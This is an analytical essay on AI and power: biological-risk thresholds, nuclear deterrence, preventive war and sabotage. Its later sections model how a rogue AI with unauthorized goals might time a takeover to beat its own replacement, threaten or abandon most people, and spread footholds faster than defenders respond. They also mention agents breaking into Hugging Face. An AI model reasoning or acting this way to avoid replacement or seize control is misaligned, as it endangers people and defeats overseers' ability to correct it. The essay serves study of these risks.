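Current models still have trouble choosing the next experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and compared the agents' choices with the laboratories' own. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their choices, so the agents may have had the knowledge without recognizing when to use it. A human expert could supply such hints, so these models may help a skilled team more than a novice.

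Machines are also taking over some of the physical work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Repeating one kind of experiment in a well-stocked laboratory is far easier than carrying out a whole project in secret. But if automated laboratories become common, their operators will have to check customers' requests, much as gene suppliers do now.

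### What developers say about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

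Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, treats the model as having reached CB-1. The company calls this a cautious assumption, because it is hard to be sure. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, because the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. None of the experts who tested the model rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields.

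The CB-2 judgment is a close one. In June, Anthropic said that the earlier Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In a small exercise on a defensive problem, graders could not reliably distinguish the work of general biologists using Mythos 5.1 from that of specialists using it. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the decision, notes that it depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work.

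Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2 during 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording sounds harder to satisfy, so a verdict of "not CB-2" may mean something different after the change.

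These thresholds matter mainly because they determine which safeguards a developer applies. Anthropic restricts biological work on its most capable models, with exceptions for vetted users. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the company reported in September that it had blocked several scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons, including one whose work showed signs of a military connection. The company could not always tell whether the research was for a weapon or a vaccine.

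Such restrictions work only while the capability stays in closed models. If open-weight models trail in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, defenders have roughly four to seven months after a closed model first gains a dangerous skill before anyone can run a model with that skill without restrictions. Governments could put stronger screening in place in that time if they had already prepared it, but they could not install new ventilation across a country's schools and hospitals.

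### What a state could win

A contagious pathogen is hard to aim. It would cross borders and reach the attacker's own people and allies, and it might mutate as it spread. A state could try to protect its population beforehand, but it would struggle to do this in secret, and the protection might fail. Even if the protection worked, the attacker would be left with few surviving trading partners and would face armed enemies with good reason to retaliate.

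A state could threaten to use such a weapon without releasing it. To make demands, however, it would have to identify itself, and its targets could respond with their own threats, including nuclear ones. A state that attacked secretly could avoid those threats, but it couldn't demand anything. An attacker could plausibly stay anonymous, because Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarizes a report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that found investigators were not fully ready to identify who was responsible for the next attack. Poor attribution weakens deterrence and makes an attack more likely, but it doesn't help the attacker rule other states.

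A lead in biology therefore looks more like a way for a state to destroy or threaten than to govern. A terrorist group that wants mass death for its own sake might not care about governing, though members who expected to be spared, as in Pimpale's example, would have to trust that they would be.

### An attacker that can't fall ill

A rogue AI system would not risk infection. The European conquest of Mexico is a partial precedent for attackers who suffer less from disease than their victims. Transformer gives an estimate of five to eight million Aztec deaths from disease in 1519 and 1520, while many of the Spaniards had probably gained immunity in childhood. The Spanish did not plan the epidemic, but it helped them. They needed survivors to farm, mine and pay taxes, and a rogue AI would need some people too.

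To carry out a biological attack, an AI system would have to persuade or deceive people into doing the physical work, or get control of automated laboratories, and either would create chances for someone to notice. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project on its own, obtaining materials for one or conducting unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

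It would also depend on people afterwards to run power plants, deliver fuel, maintain the grid, repair cooling systems and replace broken equipment. Chips wear out slowly, so they might not be the immediate problem. If a tenth of a system's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years. Electricity could fail within days or weeks if too few people were left to keep the grid running, though a site with its own solar panels and batteries might last much longer.

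Robots would have to take over nearly all of this work before the system could do without people. Suppose the system depends on 20 kinds of work, such as mining, chipmaking and electrical repair, and robots have an independent 95% chance of being able to do each one. The chance that they can do all 20 is 36%.

This dependence gives a rogue system a strong reason not to kill almost everyone in 2026, but it gives humanity only limited protection. The system might need thousands of technicians to keep existing data centers running, and perhaps millions of people to keep making new chips, but not all eight billion. It could threaten the rest, or let many die while protecting the workers it needed. It might also overestimate what its robots could do and discover the mistake only after an irreversible attack. A system that didn't care about its own survival wouldn't have this reason to hold back.

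How long the protection lasts depends more on robots and factories than on further gains in software. If physical capital doubles about once a year after AI can automate physical work, as Davidson first estimated, replacing the human workforce would probably take many years. If Kokotajlo is right that superintelligent systems might build self-replicating machines within three months, the protection could disappear almost as quickly as a lead in software. The slower estimate seems more likely while people still have to build and repair most robots. Governments would probably get some warning, because mines, power plants and robot factories are much harder to hide than a new model.

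## Nuclear deterrence and the incentive to strike first

A state that gained an advantage in hacking or biology would still face rivals with second-strike capability, meaning they could destroy its cities with nuclear weapons even after absorbing an attack. This capability is probably the largest barrier between a lead in AI and control of the world. But the fear that AI might one day remove it could start a war before anyone has removed it.

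### Why the barrier is so high

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. A country's safety therefore depended on how its forces compared with its enemies', and in the long run on the size of its economy. Nuclear weapons changed this because even the losing side in a war can use them to destroy the winner's cities. That is why North Korea can deter an invasion without a powerful ally.

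In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. He argues that a government fighting for its survival will bid very high, so a leader in AI could not safely outbid it, however rich or well armed the leader became.

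The leader could still win smaller disputes, where its rival has less reason to run the risk. It could also overpower countries without nuclear weapons if no nuclear power defended them. Early use of drones, for example, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a leader that was one of them would have to disarm or win over the other eight before it could dominate the world.

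### What it would take to disarm a rival

The leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or intercept them in flight.

To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would have to find the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and hit them all at nearly the same time. If the rival has 100 launchers in separate places and the leader has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. Fearon adds that the leader could not know its own odds. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent, whereas engineers can observe an air traffic system day after day.

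Decoys would make the search harder. Fearon draws on a book about AI and nuclear war by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining readings from many sensors to locate everything at once may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. An attacker might still find a good approximate answer, but that would be of little use if it missed even one submarine, which can carry dozens of warheads.

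The 37% figure depends on each launcher surviving or failing independently. An attack on the command system could disable many launchers at once, so this is where a lead in hacking might matter most. Fearon proposes disconnecting the most important systems from all outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. He also points out that disabling communications works only for a time, so the leader would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored contact. Some countries have also prepared for a loss of communications. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if an attack has wiped out the government.

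Intercepting the warheads looks no easier. If one surviving submarine fires 60 warheads and a defense has a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that it stops all 60 is less than 5%. The rival can also choose weapons that a missile shield doesn't cover. Worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably and small bombs smuggled into the leader's country in advance. He notes that governments have never managed to stop drug smuggling and might not stop bomb smuggling either.

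Several of these countermeasures are dangerous. A missile that accepts no messages after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back. A bomb hidden abroad could go off by accident or be stolen. A lead in AI might therefore leave deterrence intact but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He thinks that in such a world those weapons might not be among the five most urgent problems. He gives too little attention to a less extreme case, in which a government weakens its own deterrent by letting AI software it doesn't fully understand run part of its nuclear command system.

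### Hiding, finding and numbers

Submarines and mobile launchers survive only if they stay hidden. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's 2026 report on future warfare, AI will make hidden forces easier to find by quickly combining information from growing numbers of sensors. But armies can also use AI to organize elaborate deceptions, so the RAND team expects the contest between hiding and finding to stay undecided. A 2019 War on the Rocks article suggested that deception could be AI's most important military use.

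The RAND finding holds only if hiders invest in new methods, and they may not do so in time because submarines take many years to design and build. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science of detection would be fifty years past the level planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

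The paper describes a scenario without predicting dates, and the scenario concerns what scientists would know. A leader would still have to build the sensors, spread them across the oceans and keep them working while its rivals tried to destroy or fool them. This would probably take years, and the rivals would see at least some of it happening and could respond by moving their submarines. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy's submarine hunters.

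RAND's other finding is that AI favors large numbers of cheap weapons. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* illustrates this with a swarm of 950 drones that defeats a smaller number of better ones, according to a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. The best-known model of that period is Frederick Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Under this law, 100 aircraft would each have to be about 90 times as effective as a drone to match 950 drones.

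Lanchester's square law describes open battles in which everyone can shoot at everyone, so it exaggerates the value of numbers in other kinds of fighting. In a nuclear standoff, cheap machines could help both sides. A leader could send thousands of small underwater drones to look for its rival's submarines, and the rival could respond with thousands of decoys. RAND advises the American military not to plan on an unassailable first-mover advantage in AI.

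### Whether a lead of months would be enough

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks superintelligence would overcome these obstacles, and he compares its effect to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as sensors and guided weapons. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

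He thinks this would hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across borders and sabotage the launchers. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. To show what good defenses can already do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. At that rate, about three of 300 nuclear missiles would still get through.

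Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows only what a technological lead does to a conventional army. It also gives little support to the claim that a lead of months could be decisive. If a century of military progress took a decade, a four-month lead would equal a little over three years of progress at the ordinary pace. For four months to equal the 20-year lead that Aschenbrenner says the coalition had, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as usual.

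His case for months rests on a separate argument that a rapid intelligence explosion might take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within that time. The first superintelligent systems could then use weapons that need little manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down whole armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, or new pathogens. He claims only that this is plausible. The hacking would have to reach systems that their owners have disconnected, and the threats would have to work on officers in submarines who may already have their orders.

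Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader would need a substantial lead, perhaps many levels of capability. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics is advancing too slowly for a leader to produce them quickly. Only a swift and very large lead could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, for instance by giving the leader an entirely new kind of weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether anyone could gain such a lead, but they think a follower could often prevent one by stealing the leader's model or attacking its data centers.

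The reply is more convincing for leads as short as those of 2026. None of the methods that Aschenbrenner describes exists at the necessary scale, and most would take years to build even with perfect designs. His argument would be much stronger if AI could run factories and build more of them without human labor. Even then, the leader would have to finish building what it needed before its rivals adapted.

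### How fear of a future advantage can start a war

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on who would win should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail to reach one. Each side knows things about its own strength that it has an incentive to hide or exaggerate. Even with full information, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement.

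The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 illustrates the first problem. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence and a good plan, but it could not reveal these strengths to the Russians without spoiling the plan. A leader in AI would have a similar difficulty, because proving that it could break into a rival's network would show the rival which flaw to fix.

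The second problem can cause war even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose a follower has a 40% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would do it harm equal to 20% of everything at stake. A strike is then worth 20% of the stakes to it. If the follower expects the leader's AI to improve until it can keep only 10% of the stakes, it does better by striking now. It would hold back if it could trust the leader's promise to always leave it 30%.

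The leader would want to make that promise. It has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and if it would also lose 20% of the stakes by fighting, war is worth 40% to it. Keeping the promise would leave it with 70%. But once the leader has its advantage, it can take 90%. The follower foresees this, doesn't believe the promise and attacks. On average, the two sides end up sharing 60% of the stakes, although both would have preferred to divide all of them. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would like a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

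In this example the follower attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon describes German leaders in 1914 in these terms. They feared that Russia, which was growing stronger, would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, whether or not it ever attacked. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

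Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. In his model, war destroys a share *d* of whatever the two sides are fighting over, and the follower's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ. A follower that cares enough about the future attacks if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the follower attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, that drop would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A nuclear war would destroy at least half the stakes, so nuclear weapons should discourage preventive war as well as conquest.

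The formula assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. Suppose the follower again has a 40% chance of winning, and a war now would destroy half the stakes. Fighting now is then worth 20% of the stakes to it. If a later war would also destroy half, even a leader that was certain to win would gain only 50% by fighting, so the follower could bargain for as much as half. But a leader that had learned to disarm its rival without damage could take everything. The follower would then have reason to fight now, even though the war would be terribly destructive. A nuclear power would therefore fear losing its second strike more than it would fear the leader's growing wealth or better army.

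An advantage for whoever moves first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose either of two states would win 70% of the time by attacking first, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stakes by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 60% of the stakes to each state, and no division can give both that much. If each would lose 25% by fighting, attacking first would be worth only 45%, and an even split would keep the peace. Powell shows that this is another case of shifting power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

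AI could increase this danger in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments that fear for their nuclear forces to move closer to launching at the first sign of an attack, even an ambiguous one. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a war could start because one side thought the other was about to attempt a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

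People disagree about whether a faster race increases or reduces the danger. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, answers that speed makes developers cut corners. Powell's result also counts against Kreps's argument, because large, rapid shifts in power make promises unbelievable. Her argument is better suited to a race in which both sides advance together.

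The historical evidence is mixed. The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Fearon thinks fear of decline usually makes war more likely only in combination with other causes. The United States did not go to war to keep its nuclear monopoly.

Current writers are just as divided. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that would tempt a state to fight over such systems. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of opinion on how likely a preventive attack is. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon also thought a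 planned first strike unlikely and worried more about two frightened governments in a crisis.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A follower that fears the leader's AI could try to sabotage the project instead of starting a war. If the follower would lose only 2% of the stakes through sabotage and its consequences, Powell's formula suggests that it could have reason to try once it expected its chance of winning a war to fall by little more than two percentage points. Sabotage is still much more likely than war, although the formula overstates the temptation because sabotage only buys time, while winning a war might settle the dispute for good.

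In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on the incentive to strike first. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and secret interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centers and power stations, and bomb them as a last resort. A state that expected this would not try. Hendrycks and his coauthors think that the great powers are already close to this situation, and that clear rules about how each side would escalate could make it stable.

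Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no developer can currently protect its data centers against a determined state, and that a missile would stop work in one almost instantly. Critics mostly doubt that a rival would know when to act. Satellite photographs of a data center don't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. The decisive advance might also be a better algorithm that requires no new construction.

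A rival that acted on weak evidence would often attack the wrong project. Suppose one project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and spies detect 90% of the real ones but raise a false alarm about 10% of the others. About five alarms in six would be false. Waiting for better evidence would reduce false alarms but might leave too little time to stop a real bid, especially if progress was speeding up.

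The other common objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. Soviet missiles in Cuba were a clear trigger, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew a great deal during 2026, but no single week's increase would have seemed to justify bombing a data center. A leader could advance in small steps until it was too late for rivals to stop it.

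Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to the critics in 2025, arguing that large AI projects are hard to hide because they need huge data centers and many employees, and because company security is weak enough for spies to learn a great deal about what goes on inside. They consider the most important threshold to be the point at which AI systems take over the work of AI research, and a rival could watch for that without measuring a model's exact ability. They added that nuclear deterrence also worked despite imperfect information and some ambiguity about what would provoke a response.

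Their answer about spying is plausible for 2026, but it depends on companies staying easy to spy on. A leader that took the threat seriously would improve its security, and its rivals would then know less just as they had more reason to worry. Brundage suggests a partial remedy that relies on inspections. Chips can do only a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors who knew where the advanced chips were and what most of them had been doing could work out the maximum amount of computing power left unaccounted for. But inspections would require cooperation, which the threat of sabotage is supposed to make unnecessary.

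The answer about ambiguity is weaker. Both sides in the Cold War could recognize a nuclear attack, even if they were unsure what would lead to one. With AI, a state may be unsure whether its rival has committed the forbidden act at all. Secret sabotage is also hard to attribute, and a threat deters only if the rival knows who is making it.

In a paper for RAND, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite approach, a strategy called AGI Rideout that borrows from the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and develop ways to counter whatever new AI-enabled forces a rival produced, so that an attacker would gain little by striking first.

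The two strategies conflict, because deterrence by sabotage works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, and Rideout is meant to make them less vulnerable. If the leader alone became resilient, a frightened follower might decide that small-scale sabotage was useless and turn to something worse. Resilience seems safest when the follower has it too, and when it protects the follower's nuclear forces as well as its data centers.

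### Promises that a rival could believe

A leader could reduce the danger by convincing its rivals that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call a strategy of restraint. Rivals would be hard to convince. In the worked example, a leader that promised its rival 30% of the stakes would keep 70%, but it could take 90% by breaking the promise. The promise is believable only if the penalty for breaking it is worth more than 20% of the stakes to the leader.

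Public promises usually work through reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise the next time they deal with the country that broke it, but a dominant power might not need their cooperation again. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it had the advantage and then stop. Penalties that look large today could also seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

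They put more hope in what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to overwhelm its rivals later. The measures they consider include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behavior, using hardware that prevents systems from having certain capabilities, and setting stricter rules on who in government may use the most powerful models. Several of their more ambitious ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. A rule in a model's instructions is also easy to rewrite, so a rival would probably want to inspect it regularly.

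Fearon's 1995 article points to an older method, in which a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength or letting its rival gain something comparable, as European powers did when they compensated one another for conquests. A leader in AI could share defensive tools, sell its rival more chips, or avoid threatening the rival's submarines. Patell and Guest note that the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. This may be the most promising precedent, because a rival can see whether the leader is building the sensors and interceptors needed for a disarming strike.

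A leader can avert a first strike without fully convincing its rival that it will show restraint. The follower may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to gain one, or that the leader would use it. Suppose the follower would keep 10% of the stakes if all three doubts proved wrong and 40% otherwise, while a strike is again worth 20%. It would strike only if it thought the 10% outcome more than two-thirds likely. If it is 90% sure that each doubt is wrong, that outcome is 73% likely and the follower strikes. If the leader's promises and precautions make it only 70% sure that the leader would use an advantage, the likelihood falls to 57% and the follower waits.

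The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement could make a launch by faulty software less likely, but it doesn't address the commitment problem, because it doesn't limit what either country may build or how it may use a lead. In 2025, Brundage saw little appetite for joint efforts to reduce the risks and called relations between the two countries acrimonious.

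Verification is a large part of the difficulty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Brundage, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors checking a treaty would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards to make military systems recognizable. The two governments may find it easier to cooperate against dangers they share. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game-theoretic model of the race to include misuse and loss of control, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Fearon thinks both countries have an interest in keeping AI-assisted weapons away from terrorists.

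### A rogue system that expects to be replaced

An AI system with unauthorized goals could be in the same position as the declining state, except that the threat it faces is replacement rather than a stronger rival. Suppose it has a 5% chance of seizing control if it acts now. If it waited until it was more capable, it would have a 30% chance, but there is only a 10% chance that it would still be in place by then. Waiting therefore gives it a 3% chance overall (30% of 10%), so it does better by acting now, even with a 95% chance of failing.

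With these odds, the system would wait only if it had more than a one-in-six chance of lasting long enough. Developers replace their models often, and a system with a one-in-five chance of being replaced each month has about an 11% chance of surviving ten months. Nuclear threats would hardly discourage it, since its computers would probably be in the same country as the people it was trying to overthrow.

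The calculation depends on what the system wants and believes. If it cared only about its current task, being replaced wouldn't matter to it. If it expected its successor to have the same goals, it could leave the attempt to the successor, which would have better odds. And if it could get 6% of what it wanted by cooperating with its developers, but would lose this by rebelling, cooperation would be better than a 5% chance of getting everything. Developers could offer such a bargain, for example by promising to store the system's parameters instead of deleting them. But the system couldn't enforce the promise, just as the follower can't enforce the leader's promises.

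Developers also have a reason to act early, because a system they can switch off today may be harder to switch off next year. Replacing a model they distrust usually means only spending money and perhaps losing some of their lead, whereas a preventive war could kill millions of people. If developers replace models often, a rogue system has reason to attempt a takeover earlier, when it is less likely to succeed. This is good for humanity as long as failed attempts do limited damage, but Sotala's lower threshold for catastrophe implies that some failures could still kill a great many people.

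Failed early attempts by rogue AI systems could serve as warnings. Suppose a series of systems each try once with a 5% chance of success, and people notice half of the failures. The chance that people notice a failure before any system succeeds is about 90%. If each system waited until it had a 30% chance of success, that figure would be only 54%. People are therefore more likely to get a warning in time to respond if rogue systems are impatient.

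People would also have to recognize the warning. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people could treat the incident as a badly secured experiment, and a real bid for control might look much the same at first. Developers could dismiss such a bid as a software error, or fix the one weakness it exposed and carry on. Rivals might even suspect a government was behind it.

Failed attempts, which serve as warnings, come from systems that expect to be replaced or that misjudge their chances. A system that expected to stay in place, or trusted its successors to continue its plans, would have reason to behave well until its chances were good. A long period without failed attempts could therefore mean either that no system has dangerous goals or that the systems with such goals can wait.

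## Whether slightly weaker defenders could stop a rogue system that strikes first

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that the first rogue systems to attack may be only about as capable as humanity, or weaker, because a system that expects its developer to replace it would lose its chance by waiting. People who trust in a balance of power think the defenders would usually win. Critics doubt that the defenders would act in time, or that their own AI systems would stay on their side.

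### The case for a balance of power

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, expects the restraints that work on people and companies to work on AI too. He told Gizmodo Australia that society has many checks and balances to keep evil from gaining unlimited power, and that rules and laws stop profit-seeking companies from wrecking the economy. Defenders would also start with control of most physical assets. A government can order a company to switch off a data center, and police can enter the building. A rogue system would have to gain that kind of control while running on computers that other people own.

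Defenders also have the advantage of numbers. Suppose there are 20 leading AI systems and one of them, 10% stronger than each of the others, goes rogue. If the other 19 all resist, together they are about 17 times as strong as the attacker. If only five resist, they are still 4.5 times as strong, and the contest success function with *m* = 8 gives the attacker less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning. The attacker would be stronger only if a single defender resisted. The argument depends much more on how many defenders act than on how strong each one is. It also assumes that they can combine their efforts, which is easier when they search for flaws than when they all try to protect the same network.

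Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes the case in more detail. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was answering the scenario that Kokotajlo helped write. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories, releases a dozen pathogens in major cities in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

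He guesses that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop even measles. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would be just about enough, but a 10-fold cut would not.

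Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from striking first, because it would have a lot to lose. The same risk would be less of a deterrent to a system that expected its developer to delete it next month. Buterin doesn't claim that people would escape such an attack unharmed.

To defend against an extremely persuasive AI, he proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. The persuader would then face a person and a slightly weaker AI together. If there were too little time to equip everyone, equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

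Buterin says all of this depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must not be able to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking. And it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely, and thinks building up one dominant AI could make people less safe, even if its makers believe it is well behaved.

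Buterin also accepts that a fast enough takeoff could upset the balance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he noted that growth faster than exponential widens a small lead. In the worst case, whoever made a sudden leap would use it to find all the other improvements first and take over.

### Why critics expect the defenders to lose

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could win without being smarter than people. AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and they would have the advantage if they coordinated. AI developers are still far from running as many agents as there are people. Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 agents at work in 2026, and that number would have to double 18 times to match the world's population, although an agent can work faster than a person and doesn't sleep.

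Karnofsky's argument that the defenders could lose rests mainly on their AI systems joining the rogue. If 14 of the other 19 systems in the earlier example joined it, the attackers would be three times as strong as the five that stayed loyal.

Steven Byrnes (*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, 2022) thinks good AI systems would often fail to stop a rogue one, even if none of them changed sides. Attack may be easier than defense, defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust a good AI enough to let it act. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The measures he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building artificial general intelligence, or relying on a friendly AI that doesn't let people correct it or switch it off. Relying on such an AI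 would be very risky while nobody can reliably check that it is friendly, because people couldn't undo a mistake.

Replying to Buterin in the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agreed that a rival with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack quickly enough. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome, because the stronger system could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during an intelligence explosion. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy system, and he expected the extra work of building one to set a company back by more than three months.

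In April 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about two and a half months of each other on Epoch's index. The industry therefore met Kokotajlo's first condition, but nobody can say whether it met the second.

Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, since both a takeover and the physical defenses against it would take years. The two positions fit different kinds of attack. In hacking, models went from never solving AISI's hardest simulated network to solving it every time in one generation. If an attacker first has to build factories and robots, six months is a much smaller share of the time defenders have to respond.

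According to Lawfare, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave three questions unsettled in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The evidence from 2026 can't settle that question either, but it shows how well companies noticed, traced and stopped out-of-control agents.

### Why delay can matter more than skill

A foothold is any computer or account that an attacker controls. If footholds double every six hours, an attacker that starts with one has 16 after a day and about a million after five days, unless it runs out of targets. A slightly less capable attacker that needs 10% longer for each doubling has about 300,000 after five days. Defenders could make up for this difference by responding eleven hours earlier, when the faster attacker would also have about 300,000.

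Defenders who can remove only a fixed number of footholds per hour must start before the attacker adds footholds faster than that. If they start later, they fall further and further behind. The table shows the latest time they can start if footholds double every six hours.

| Footholds removed per hour | Latest time to start |
|---|---|
| 100 | 58.5 hours after the attack begins |
| 110 | 59.4 hours |
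| 200 | 64.5 hours |
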